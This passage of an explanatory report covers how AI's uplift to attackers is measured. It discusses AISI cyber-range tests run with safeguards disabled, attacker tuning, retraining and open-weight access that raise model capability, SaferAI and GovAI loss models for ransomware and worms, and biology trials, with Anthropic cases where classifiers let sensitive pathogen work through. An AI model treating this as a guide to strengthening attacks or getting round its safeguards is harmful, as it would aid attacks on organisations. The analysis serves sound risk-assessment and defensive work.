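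These results are more direct evidence of how much AI helps novices than earlier range results were. When models could do only parts of an attack, a person had to supply the missing skill, so a model's unaided score gave little idea of what a novice could achieve with it. The user's skill matters much less when a model needs only an objective. However, AISI did not test this with novices, and its specialists set up the agent and its connection to the network. They also tested the models with cyber safeguards disabled, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance.

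The NCSC nevertheless treated the result as urgent. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. The five hours in that headline is about a third of the median time, so it presumably describes an unusually fast run.

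### Differences between a range and a real network

A real company may have people watching its network who can cut off an intruder. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI system to respond to an incident. A security team would have a good deal of time to notice a 15-hour run, and more to notice GPT-6 Astra's 42-hour run. The tests can't show whether a team would have noticed, or whether the models would have worked more quietly if being caught had mattered.

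Zorz lists other conditions that made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Because of a configuration mistake, the models also reached protected systems without first breaking into the company's outer machines, which a real outsider would have had to do.

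Some differences may have made the test harder. The simulated network was small and tidy, with no staff to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that often give attackers a way into real organisations. It also ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations now rely partly on cloud services. It is therefore hard to know whether AISI's result overstates or understates what the models could do to a typical company. The absence of live defenders is fairly realistic for the many small organisations that have no security team.

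Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that this is complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. A model that fails against a bank's security team might still succeed against a school. Evaluators would therefore need defenders of several skill levels, just as RAND needed attackers of several skill levels. The defenders would also need AI, because tests of attack alone don't measure how AI helps defenders.

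### What a determined attacker could add

Most evaluators give a model a fixed budget, standard supporting software and a few attempts. A determined attacker can spend more, adapt the software and keep trying. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of at least one success. On a real network the attempts would not be independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders or lead them to close the way in. Persistence therefore helps most when an attacker can try against many victims or practise on a private copy of the target's software.

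Two weeks of concentrated work on the instructions and tools supporting one model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, according to the AISI trends report. The improved version also matched the performance of a less refined one with about 13% as much computation. A skilled group could do similar work, while a novice would probably rely on what others had published.

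Attackers can also modify the model itself if they can download it or if its provider sells further training. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, describes how Princeton University researchers improved an agent's success rate on a set of security puzzles by more than 40% with less than $36 of computing time. They tried several approaches, including repeated attempts, better instructions and further training. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked. The "bubble" is the range of abilities an attacker could reach from the model as released, and Wei argues that evaluators should report how it grows with the attacker's budget rather than give a single score.

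The puzzles were far simpler than a defended network, so the 40% figure does not apply to real attacks. Wei's team also found that the gains depended on whether an agent's earlier actions left lasting effects on the system, as they would in most real break-ins.

Access to a strong enough model also matters. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, attackers could privately run a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, without its safeguards, by around mid-2027. The gap might be wider on long attacks like Zero Energy than on the tasks AISI used to measure it.

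### Testing the person and the AI together

Vaccaro and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose making trials with people a standard part of safety testing. The trials would compare three conditions: people with search engines and other ordinary tools but no AI, the AI alone, and people with the AI. RAND's trial included the first and third conditions. RAND's later exercise with Claude Code resembled the second but used newer models, so the combined results don't amount to a single three-way experiment.

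Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, U = HAI ÷ H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that people with AI do five times as well. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. In a small sample, one lucky participant could trigger that warning.

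Ratios and percentage points can also give different impressions. A rise in success rate from 1% to 5% is a fivefold increase but adds only 4 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 100% is a twofold increase and adds 50. Estimating how many more attacks will succeed requires both success rates.

Their second ratio, S = HAI ÷ max(H, AI), divides the performance of people using AI by that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. A value above 1 means that the combination beats both. RAND's challenges show a limit of this measure. If a model completes every challenge alone, no combination can have a higher success rate, and a person who interferes may lower it. S would then be at most 1, even though AI had helped novices a lot.

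Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold rise in the success rate. The size needed depends heavily on how often people succeed without AI. Detecting a rise from 10% to 50% would take about 28 people per group, while detecting a rise from 2% to 10% would take about 220 per group, more than RAND had in its whole trial. Trials are therefore least able to detect uplift on hard attacks that few people can carry out without AI.

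Researchers can't ask volunteers to commit real crimes, so they use safer substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that results on a substitute predict results on similar tasks, and would accept a substitute that explains more than a quarter of the variation. Nearly three-quarters could therefore remain unexplained, and nobody can check whether results on the safe tasks predict results in a real attack.

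Trials take months, and new models may arrive before they finish. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was worrying. This might work for small improvements to the same kind of product. It would probably have failed in RAND's case, where people with chatbots almost never finished the harder chains and, within months, an agent finished them all. A formula fitted to the chatbot results would have been based on almost no successes.

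Wei's approach is quicker and cheaper because it needs no participants, but it assumes an attacker who knows how to improve an agent. Trials with people test whether someone with a given level of skill can use the model. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require AI companies to report uplift, and that researchers agree on standard tests for measuring it. They also want trials to focus on bottleneck tasks, which evaluators can identify from records of past attacks.

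### Evidence about attackers that each design needs

Every design involves assumptions about the attacker, and threat intelligence can replace some of them with evidence.

| Design | Skill | Time | Tools | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone in a range | Whether attackers can set up and direct an agent | How long intruders usually have before defenders respond | Which agent software attackers use | Whether attackers can get the model without its safeguards |
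| Randomised trial | How many real attackers resemble each tier | How long they keep trying before they give up | What they use without AI, so that the control group is fair | Whether they use chatbots or agents, and how often refusals stop them |
| Test with adaptation | Whether they can modify software and models | How many attempts they can afford | What they have built for themselves | Whether they can download or retrain a model |
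| People alone, AI alone and both together | Their hacking skill and their experience with AI | How much they practise | Their usual tools in both conditions with people | The same models and interfaces that they use in practice |

Anthropic's and Google's records already include some of this information, such as which agent software attackers run and, more roughly, how skilled they are. An attacker with a stolen key may not care whether a run costs $168 or $429, so a test with a tight budget could underestimate what that attacker can do.

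There is less evidence about how long attackers spend on a target. RAND gave its participants eight hours, but a criminal might spend weeks on a valuable target or move on to an easier one after ten minutes. Investigators learn most about attackers who made some progress. People who tried, failed and gave up leave little evidence, yet they are the group that a trial with novices most needs to represent.

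## Turning test scores and attack data into risk estimates

To turn a success rate from a trial or a cyber range into an estimate of harm, an analyst has to judge how many attackers would use the model, how often they would try, and how much damage each success would do to the victim. Published methods range from sorting models into levels to calculating an expected loss in dollars.

### Capability levels

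The simplest method comes from Irregular, also known as Pattern Labs, which supplied the challenges for Google DeepMind's tests. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends grouping tasks by difficulty, running each one several times and calculating the success rate in each group. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate drops to a cut-off chosen by the testers, such as 10%.

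Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks at level 1, 60% at level 2, 12% at level 3 and 1% at level 4. A cut-off of 10% puts it at level 3, while one of 50% puts it at level 2. Irregular accepts that a single number loses detail, but points out that decision-makers often need one. A low cut-off seems right for attacks that a criminal can easily retry, and a higher one for attacks where a single failure would alert the victim.

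A capability level indicates danger only when compared with a threat model. Analysts identify the combinations of capabilities that would be enough for a particular attack, and the minimum level of each capability. An AI model poses that risk if it meets every minimum in at least one combination. In Irregular's example, the risk is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks on its own. A model that can only write targeted phishing messages doesn't pose this risk, but one that also has basic skill in exploiting flaws and moving through a network is much more dangerous.

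Setting the minimums separately from testing lets analysts revise them without repeating the tests when threat intelligence shows that attackers have changed their methods. However, the method gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish a model that barely meets the minimums from one that far exceeds them. It also doesn't estimate how many attacks to expect or how much damage they would do.

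### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published a method that tries to answer those questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

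| Step | What the researchers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the attacks to model | Past attacks, including Google's records of attempted AI misuse; specialists' advice |
| 2 | Divide each attack into factors and stages | The MITRE framework; case histories |
| 3 | Estimate baseline risk | Threat intelligence, crime statistics and past cases |
| 4 | Choose indicators of AI capability | Benchmarks |
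| 5 | Estimate how AI changes each factor | Expert elicitation based on benchmark tasks |
| 6 | Combine the estimates | Computer simulation |

Threat intelligence is therefore used mainly in the first three steps, and capability tests are introduced in the fourth. Experts have to connect the two, because no data set shows how much more damage attackers do when a benchmark score rises by ten points.

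SaferAI had tried out this connection earlier in 2025, in a pilot that linked scores on one benchmark, Cybench, to a single risk factor. The full method uses four factors. In the simplest case, the expected annual loss from one kind of attack is their product:

Expected annual loss = N × A × P × D

The expected loss per year is N × A × P × D, where N is the number of threat actors who carry out this kind of attack, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. Anthropic added together the parts of its risk score so that a dangerous user with no known victim would still stand out, but expected loss has to be a product because attacks that never succeed cause no loss under this definition. N and A are separate because AI may attract newcomers, which would raise N, and may let existing criminals work faster,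 which would raise A.

Google's cost scores measure the effort an attack takes. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate probabilities, which they think may suit a wider range of risks.

To choose scenarios, they combined types of actor, target and attack into 560 possibilities, then narrowed these down by asking which were common, realistic and likely to change with AI. They describe actors using RAND's "operational capacity" scale, which runs from OC1 to OC5.

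| Level | Approximate resources for one operation | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments |
| OC2 | A capable individual with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords; phishing to steal passwords for resale |
| OC3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against smaller firms; ransomware against large firms |
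| OC4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Sabotage of a regional power company; sabotage of a major one |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

### A baseline for ransomware

The appendix to the cyber paper works through one baseline in full. In this scenario, groups of about ten criminals exploit a flaw in a company's internet-facing software, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers are affiliates, meaning they use a larger gang's ransomware and give that gang a share of the proceeds.

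To estimate N, Murray and colleagues start with 700 affiliates, a figure based partly on the known size of the ransomware gang LockBit. They assume that about 200 of these affiliates are ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

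The range needs to be wide. The figure of 700 covers the affiliates of only eight gangs, and the same appendix estimates that about 80 gangs are active. Sources also differ on how often attackers both steal and encrypt data. One reported data theft in 30% of attacks involving encryption, while another found it in 96% of ransomware cases.

There is almost no direct evidence for A, the number of attacks the group attempts each year, because neither criminals nor victims publish lists of failed attacks. Murray and colleagues made rough estimates of about 150 from the working time available to the group, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep the group together. They settled on 200, giving most weight to working time.

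P is the product of the probabilities at each stage of the attack:

| Stage | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Controlling the malware from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
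| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the values in the middle column gives 6.4%. The model also includes researching targets and preparing tools, but sets both at 100% because a group that fails at either never launches the attack. It leaves out stages that help attackers but aren't essential, such as keeping access after a computer restarts.

D has two parts. Murray and colleagues assume that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery, including lost business, costs another $650,000. The total is about $0.8 million, so the expected annual loss is:

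10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

This amounts to 128 successful attacks a year. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated the criminals' ransom income and scaled it up to all affiliates. They got about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, reported for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only ransoms, and recovery makes up about four-fifths of the estimated damage. The recovery figure comes from a survey by Sophos, a security company, that asked firms about their most significant ransomware attack, so a typical attack probably costs less to recover from.

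The appendix is also inconsistent, because its estimates of 350 and 400 attempts both rely on a success rate of about 10%, but the success rates for the individual stages multiply to 6.4%. At that rate, the same reasoning would give about 550 and 625 attempts, both above the model's plausible range of 75 to 500. Murray and colleagues gave these estimates less weight, so correcting them might not have changed the final figure much, but it would probably have widened the range.

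Each baseline had one expert reviewer. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and only errors planted on purpose.

### From single values to distributions

The figure of $102 million combines the most likely value of each factor, which can be misleading when the uncertainty is lopsided. The central estimate for the number of groups is ten, for example, but the range runs from 1 to 40. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, a curve defined by a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, with a mean of (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6. If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the mean would be 13.5 groups instead of ten. They actually treat these numbers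 as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the curve's limits are wider. For probabilities, they use a related curve, the beta distribution, which only covers values between 0 and 1.

A Bayesian network holds the distributions together. It is a diagram in which each point represents an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect which others. In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark score is at the start. Setting it to a particular value changes the distributions for the stages of the attack, the number of actors and attempts, and the damage. The probability of a successful attack is then:

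P = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ to sₙ stand for success at each stage, B is the AI's benchmark score, and the vertical bar means "given". So P(s₂ | s₁, B) is the chance that an attacker using an AI with score B succeeds at the second stage after getting through the first.

Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation to multiply the distributions. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values and records the loss. It repeats this many times (100,000 for the published ransomware figures). Analysts can then use the distribution of recorded losses to find an average, a range or the chance of exceeding some limit. Using one expert per run avoids combining one person's pessimism about the number of attackers with another's optimism about defences.

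### Estimating what AI adds

Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to mark the answers.

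They then asked experts to estimate each factor, assuming attackers had full access to an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They made their estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them, as in a Delphi study.

The work is slow. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each participant, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine agreed to take part, so it used human experts only for this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, it used simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as one of five characters, such as a threat intelligence analyst or a malware reverse engineer. One human expert checked all their answers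 for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. The two groups differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. The humans' final estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

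Human experts also disagreed widely about quantities, and the disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability. The simulated experts agreed more closely, but the same language model played all five, so their opinions were not independent. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense if it can also solve all the easier ones.

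### Results for the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues calculated the risk first with the best AI scores available in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench, and then for an AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks. Estimated risk was above baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the 2025 scores, and significantly higher still with perfect scores. Models have improved so much since late 2025 that the second calculation probably reflects current risk better.

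The published ransomware figures, which come from the simulated experts, show how uncertain the results are:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual loss, AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Annual loss, AI that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value is almost the same as the baseline figure of $102 million, but this doesn't mean that AI made no difference, because the most likely value is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the baseline figure is a product of central estimates. SaferAI measures uplift by comparing the means of two simulated distributions.

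No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. Small improvements at many stages were often enough to produce it, because they multiply. For example, raising ten factors by 10% each makes the total about 2.6 times as large. The number of attempts per actor was never the main driver. AI showed no clear tendency to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and RAND's trial also had only limited evidence on this question.

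SaferAI modelled ransomware and sabotage against smaller and larger targets to see whether AI would encourage attackers to choose larger ones. The ransomware results gave little sign of this. In the sabotage scenarios, the number of attackers targeting large power companies rose more than the number targeting small ones, but the number of successful attacks on large companies rose less.

The two exceptions to the overall increase were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, where estimated risk fell with the AI of 2025. The simulated experts explained that the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. For espionage, they lowered several factors slightly, and these reductions multiplied into a large overall effect. Part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. Some replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical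 one, which lowers the mean even if the central estimate stays the same. For example, with a central estimate of 10 groups, narrowing the range from 1 to 40 down to 5 to 15 lowers the PERT mean from 13.5 to 10, without any change in the expert's view of AI. Narrowing ranges in this way may also have hidden part of the uplift in other scenarios.

Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think comparisons between scenarios may still help defenders set priorities. That seems reasonable where the differences are large, but small differences in the ranking may mean nothing, because the problem with ranges affects some scenarios more than others.

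### GovAI's estimates for computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) use a simpler model for a rarer kind of attack. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti study worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, such as WannaCry, which they estimate caused about $1 billion of damage in 2017, and NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion the same year.

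Halstead and Righetti identify one main bottleneck, an "elite exploit" that works on more than ten million systems, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. The history of worms supports this choice. In a data set of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, individual hackers appear to have launched many of the early ones. Such attacks became rare after software companies improved email filtering and updates. The only two worms after 2008 were WannaCry and NotPetya, and both used exploits from the US National Security Agency that had leaked in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti distrust the damage figures, which include more than $60 billion each for two worms of 2003 and 2004, so they use the data set mainly for the trend and the attackers' motives.

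For each class of threat actor, the model multiplies capability, willingness and damage. If pᵢ is the probability that class i is both able and willing to launch a worm in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is:

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With two classes at 10% and 20%, this gives 28%. Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected loss from the first major worm of the year. Halstead and Righetti leave out later attacks because the first attack might inspire imitators or prompt defenders to act.

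They use the result of a hypothetical study instead of a benchmark score, supposing that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. This result is much closer to harm than a score on a set of puzzles, so experts have less to guess. But nobody has run the study. RAND's trial had a similar design but much easier tasks.

Under that condition, the model's estimate of the additional expected damage from the first worm is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good records directly about the overall risk. Their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under the same condition, and their median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Asking for the total as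 well as its parts is a useful check that SaferAI's study lacks. However, the respondents had all read a shortened draft of the GovAI report, which may have influenced their answers.

Between 17 and 21 people answered each round of the survey, and only four of those in the second round were cybersecurity experts. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers, and they answered before Claude Mythos appeared. The median expert expected AI to meet the condition in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already meet the condition.

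The formula may understate the danger from large groups of individuals. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers. If capability were 25% and one of them wanted to release a worm, there would be a 25% chance that this person could. If ten wanted to, the chance that at least one could would be about 94%. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because it multiplies willingness by 25% each time. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of actors might have been better, and SaferAI's method includes one.

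They also defend using simple models, because extra factors give researchers more choices that outsiders can't easily check, and simple models often forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce. SaferAI divides attacks into more stages to find out where AI helps most. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate different stages, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could actually happen. When one bottleneck dominates, as with worms, the simpler model seems better.

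### Using Bayesian networks to set thresholds

Most AI companies base their danger thresholds on what a model can do. With a distribution of losses, a company or regulator could instead set a limit on harm, such as a 5% chance that expected losses exceed $1 billion a year. Murray and colleagues cite a similar limit in aviation, an American rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

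A proposal from January 2026 would use Bayesian networks to set such risk thresholds for AI, whereas SaferAI uses its networks mainly to estimate risk. A regulator could combine the two by agreeing on a risk limit, then looking for the benchmark score at which estimated risk crosses it.

In principle, investigators could also use evidence from incidents to update a network's estimates. If they found that attackers were getting into computer systems more often than expected, for example, they could enter that finding and recalculate the other probabilities. SaferAI's networks don't fully support this because the experts estimated only the probabilities needed to calculate overall success. Analysts can't use the networks to calculate, for instance, how success at one stage changes the odds at any other. Updating them from threat intelligence would require many more estimates, and the experts'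 time was already limited.

The ransomware figures show that the wording of a threshold could decide whether a model is allowed. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely loss was far below $1 billion, but the chance of exceeding $1 billion was more than 5%. The model would therefore have met a $1 billion limit on the most likely loss but not a 5% limit on the chance of a billion-dollar loss. There is also no agreement on what amount of damage a threshold should use. Halstead and Righetti note that a Californian law uses $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion, and they leave the choice of an acceptable level to others.

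### Assumptions that could change the answer

SaferAI's formula multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, given success at the one before, so it doesn't require the stages to be independent, contrary to a common objection. But experts may not actually estimate these conditional chances. Suppose that attackers succeed at each of nine stages 90% of the time against poorly defended companies and 50% of the time against well-defended ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. An expert who thinks of the average company would give a sensible-looking 70% for every stage, which makes the overall success rate 4%. The true rate is about 19%, almost five times as high, because attackers who get through the early stages are mostly attacking poorly defended companies.

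A related weakness is that the simulation appears to draw the number of attempts and the success rate separately within each expert's answers, which would include combinations that are unlikely given the records. Some of the evidence for the number of attempts came from dividing the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate. If the true rate is lower, there must have been more attempts to produce the same number of victims.

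The GovAI formula treats each class of actor as an independent source of danger, but the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to North Korea and Russia, both followed the same leak. If one event tends to enable several attackers at once, the chance of at least one attack is lower than the formula gives, and the chance of several together is higher.

Attackers' behaviour also changes faster than the data. A gang called Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' data but increasingly only steals it, which removes a stage from the risk model. According to Sophos, the average ransom payment halved in a year, from $2 million to $1 million. Murray and colleagues therefore expect to revise or replace their risk models regularly. Their estimates are higher than they would otherwise be because they assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards and because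 they haven't modelled defenders' use of AI. They left that out because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster.

An entirely new kind of attack is harder to include in these estimates because its baseline has no actors or attempts, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. The estimates are therefore least informative about attacks that only AI would make possible.

The benchmarks are weak evidence for several factors. SaferAI found no suitable test of social engineering, the manipulation of people, yet the amateur phishing scenario had the largest uplift with 2025 AI. The simulated experts based this on AI's ability to write personal messages and research victims, which neither benchmark measures. In the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues linked the size of the ransom to Cybench because Cybench includes encryption tasks, though they acknowledged that the two are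 probably only weakly related.

Even a relevant benchmark loses information when it becomes an input to the risk model. Each factor in the risk model depends on the hardest task the AI can solve, but AIs fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones. For BountyBench, SaferAI deals with this by adding up the difficulty ranks of the solved tasks. An AI that solved only tasks 1, 3 and 12 would score 16. Tasks 1 to 5 add up to 15, so the calculation would treat the AI as able to solve the first five, although it had failed three of them and solved a much harder one.

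### The charge of false precision

A figure such as $102 million can look like a measurement, and people may give it more weight than the evidence supports. Halstead and Righetti take this concern seriously, but reply that the usual alternative, qualitative judgement, has its own biases, and that explicit numbers let people see where they disagree. In their survey, respondents broadly agreed on the size of the overall risk but disagreed sharply about whether states would be willing to release a worm and what mid-level attackers could do, so researchers now know which questions to study. The agreement on the total is also less reassuring than it seems, because it may partly come from opposite errors that cancelled out.

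Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in losses and none appears, someone can look for the mistake, whereas almost any outcome is compatible with a "significant" increase. Their own appendix supports the argument. It gives every step, so a reader can discover that the attempt estimates and the final calculation use different success rates, which a rating of "high risk" would have hidden.

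The usual remedy for false precision is to report a range, but a range covers only the uncertainty that people thought to include. The published ransomware range reflects the estimates of five simulated experts. It leaves out the much higher estimates of the nine humans, the possibility that everyone misjudged how the stages depend on one another, and new kinds of attack. The true uncertainty must therefore be wider than a factor of 200, which makes the numbers more useful for finding which assumption matters most than for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

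Comparing forecasts with actual losses would be the best way to improve these estimates. This is difficult for the worm survey because many of its questions concern a study that nobody has carried out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 that covered financial losses from cybercrime and used different scenarios of AI progress for many of its questions. Researchers will be able to check forecasts of total losses against later crime figures, provided that the way victims report losses doesn't change too much. Forecasts tied to a scenario are harder to score because only the scenario closest to reality can be tested. Even an accurate forecast of total losses wouldn't show how much AI had contributed.

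## Applying the approach to biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and influence operations

Hackers attack thousands of organisations every year, so forecasters can eventually compare their estimates with reported losses. The available evidence is different for other kinds of misuse. Biological attacks are so rare that assessors have to rely mainly on tests of AI models. Terrorist attacks are also uncommon, but researchers can sometimes interview former members of terrorist groups. Fraud is common, but victims seldom know whether a person or a machine deceived them. Analysts of influence operations can collect thousands of posts, but they may still not know whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

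### Biological misuse

Chemical, biological and radiological attacks are rare, so there is little history from which to estimate a baseline. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy at West Point, attribute this rarity largely to the difficulty of making and deploying the weapons. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. Assessors therefore want to know whether AI removes the difficulty, and two studies from February 2026 tested this on novices.

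*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology tasks done on a computer that involve knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Participants were about four times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

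Results in a real laboratory were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 153 novices attempted five tasks that together represent a virology procedure. Half could use language models and the rest had only the internet. Each participant had up to 156 hours (39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks), compared with eight hours in RAND's hacking trial.

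Four people with language models (about 5%) completed the procedure, compared with five without (almost 7%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The completion figures have the same weakness as RAND's, because so few people finished. By a rough calculation, they can't rule out an increase of about 6 percentage points, which would nearly double the success rate.

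The two results are compatible if novices are held back mainly by a lack of practical skill. A chatbot can tell a novice the right answer to a question about cell culture, but the novice still has to keep the cells alive. But the studies also differed in participants, tasks and scoring, so practical skill may not explain the whole gap. The laboratory trial used chatbots from mid-2025. Better models might give better advice when an experiment goes wrong, which is probably when a beginner needs it most.

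Anthropic used capability tests to decide how strict its biological safeguards should be. According to its September 2026 report, evaluations put two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic therefore aimed those models' safeguards mostly at novices, blocking material that might help them recreate known weapons. It can't give the same assurance about its current models, so it restricts a much wider range of biological questions on recent ones, most notably Claude Fable 5.

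Anthropic's investigators then found misuse by highly skilled people instead. All five biological cases in the report concern working scientists, most with links to state institutions. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

In two of the virus cases, the safeguards worked much as Anthropic had planned. In one, classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. In the other, they limited a researcher working on avian influenza to Anthropic's weakest models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. That is consistent with the test results for its older models, although Anthropic made both judgements.

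The classifiers allowed most of the work in the other three cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the proposal was about weakening a virus. The toxin projects had largely therapeutic aims and concerned new compounds. Anthropic had deliberately left such research open because its threat model was a novice copying a known weapon. It now believes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes that verify who the user is.

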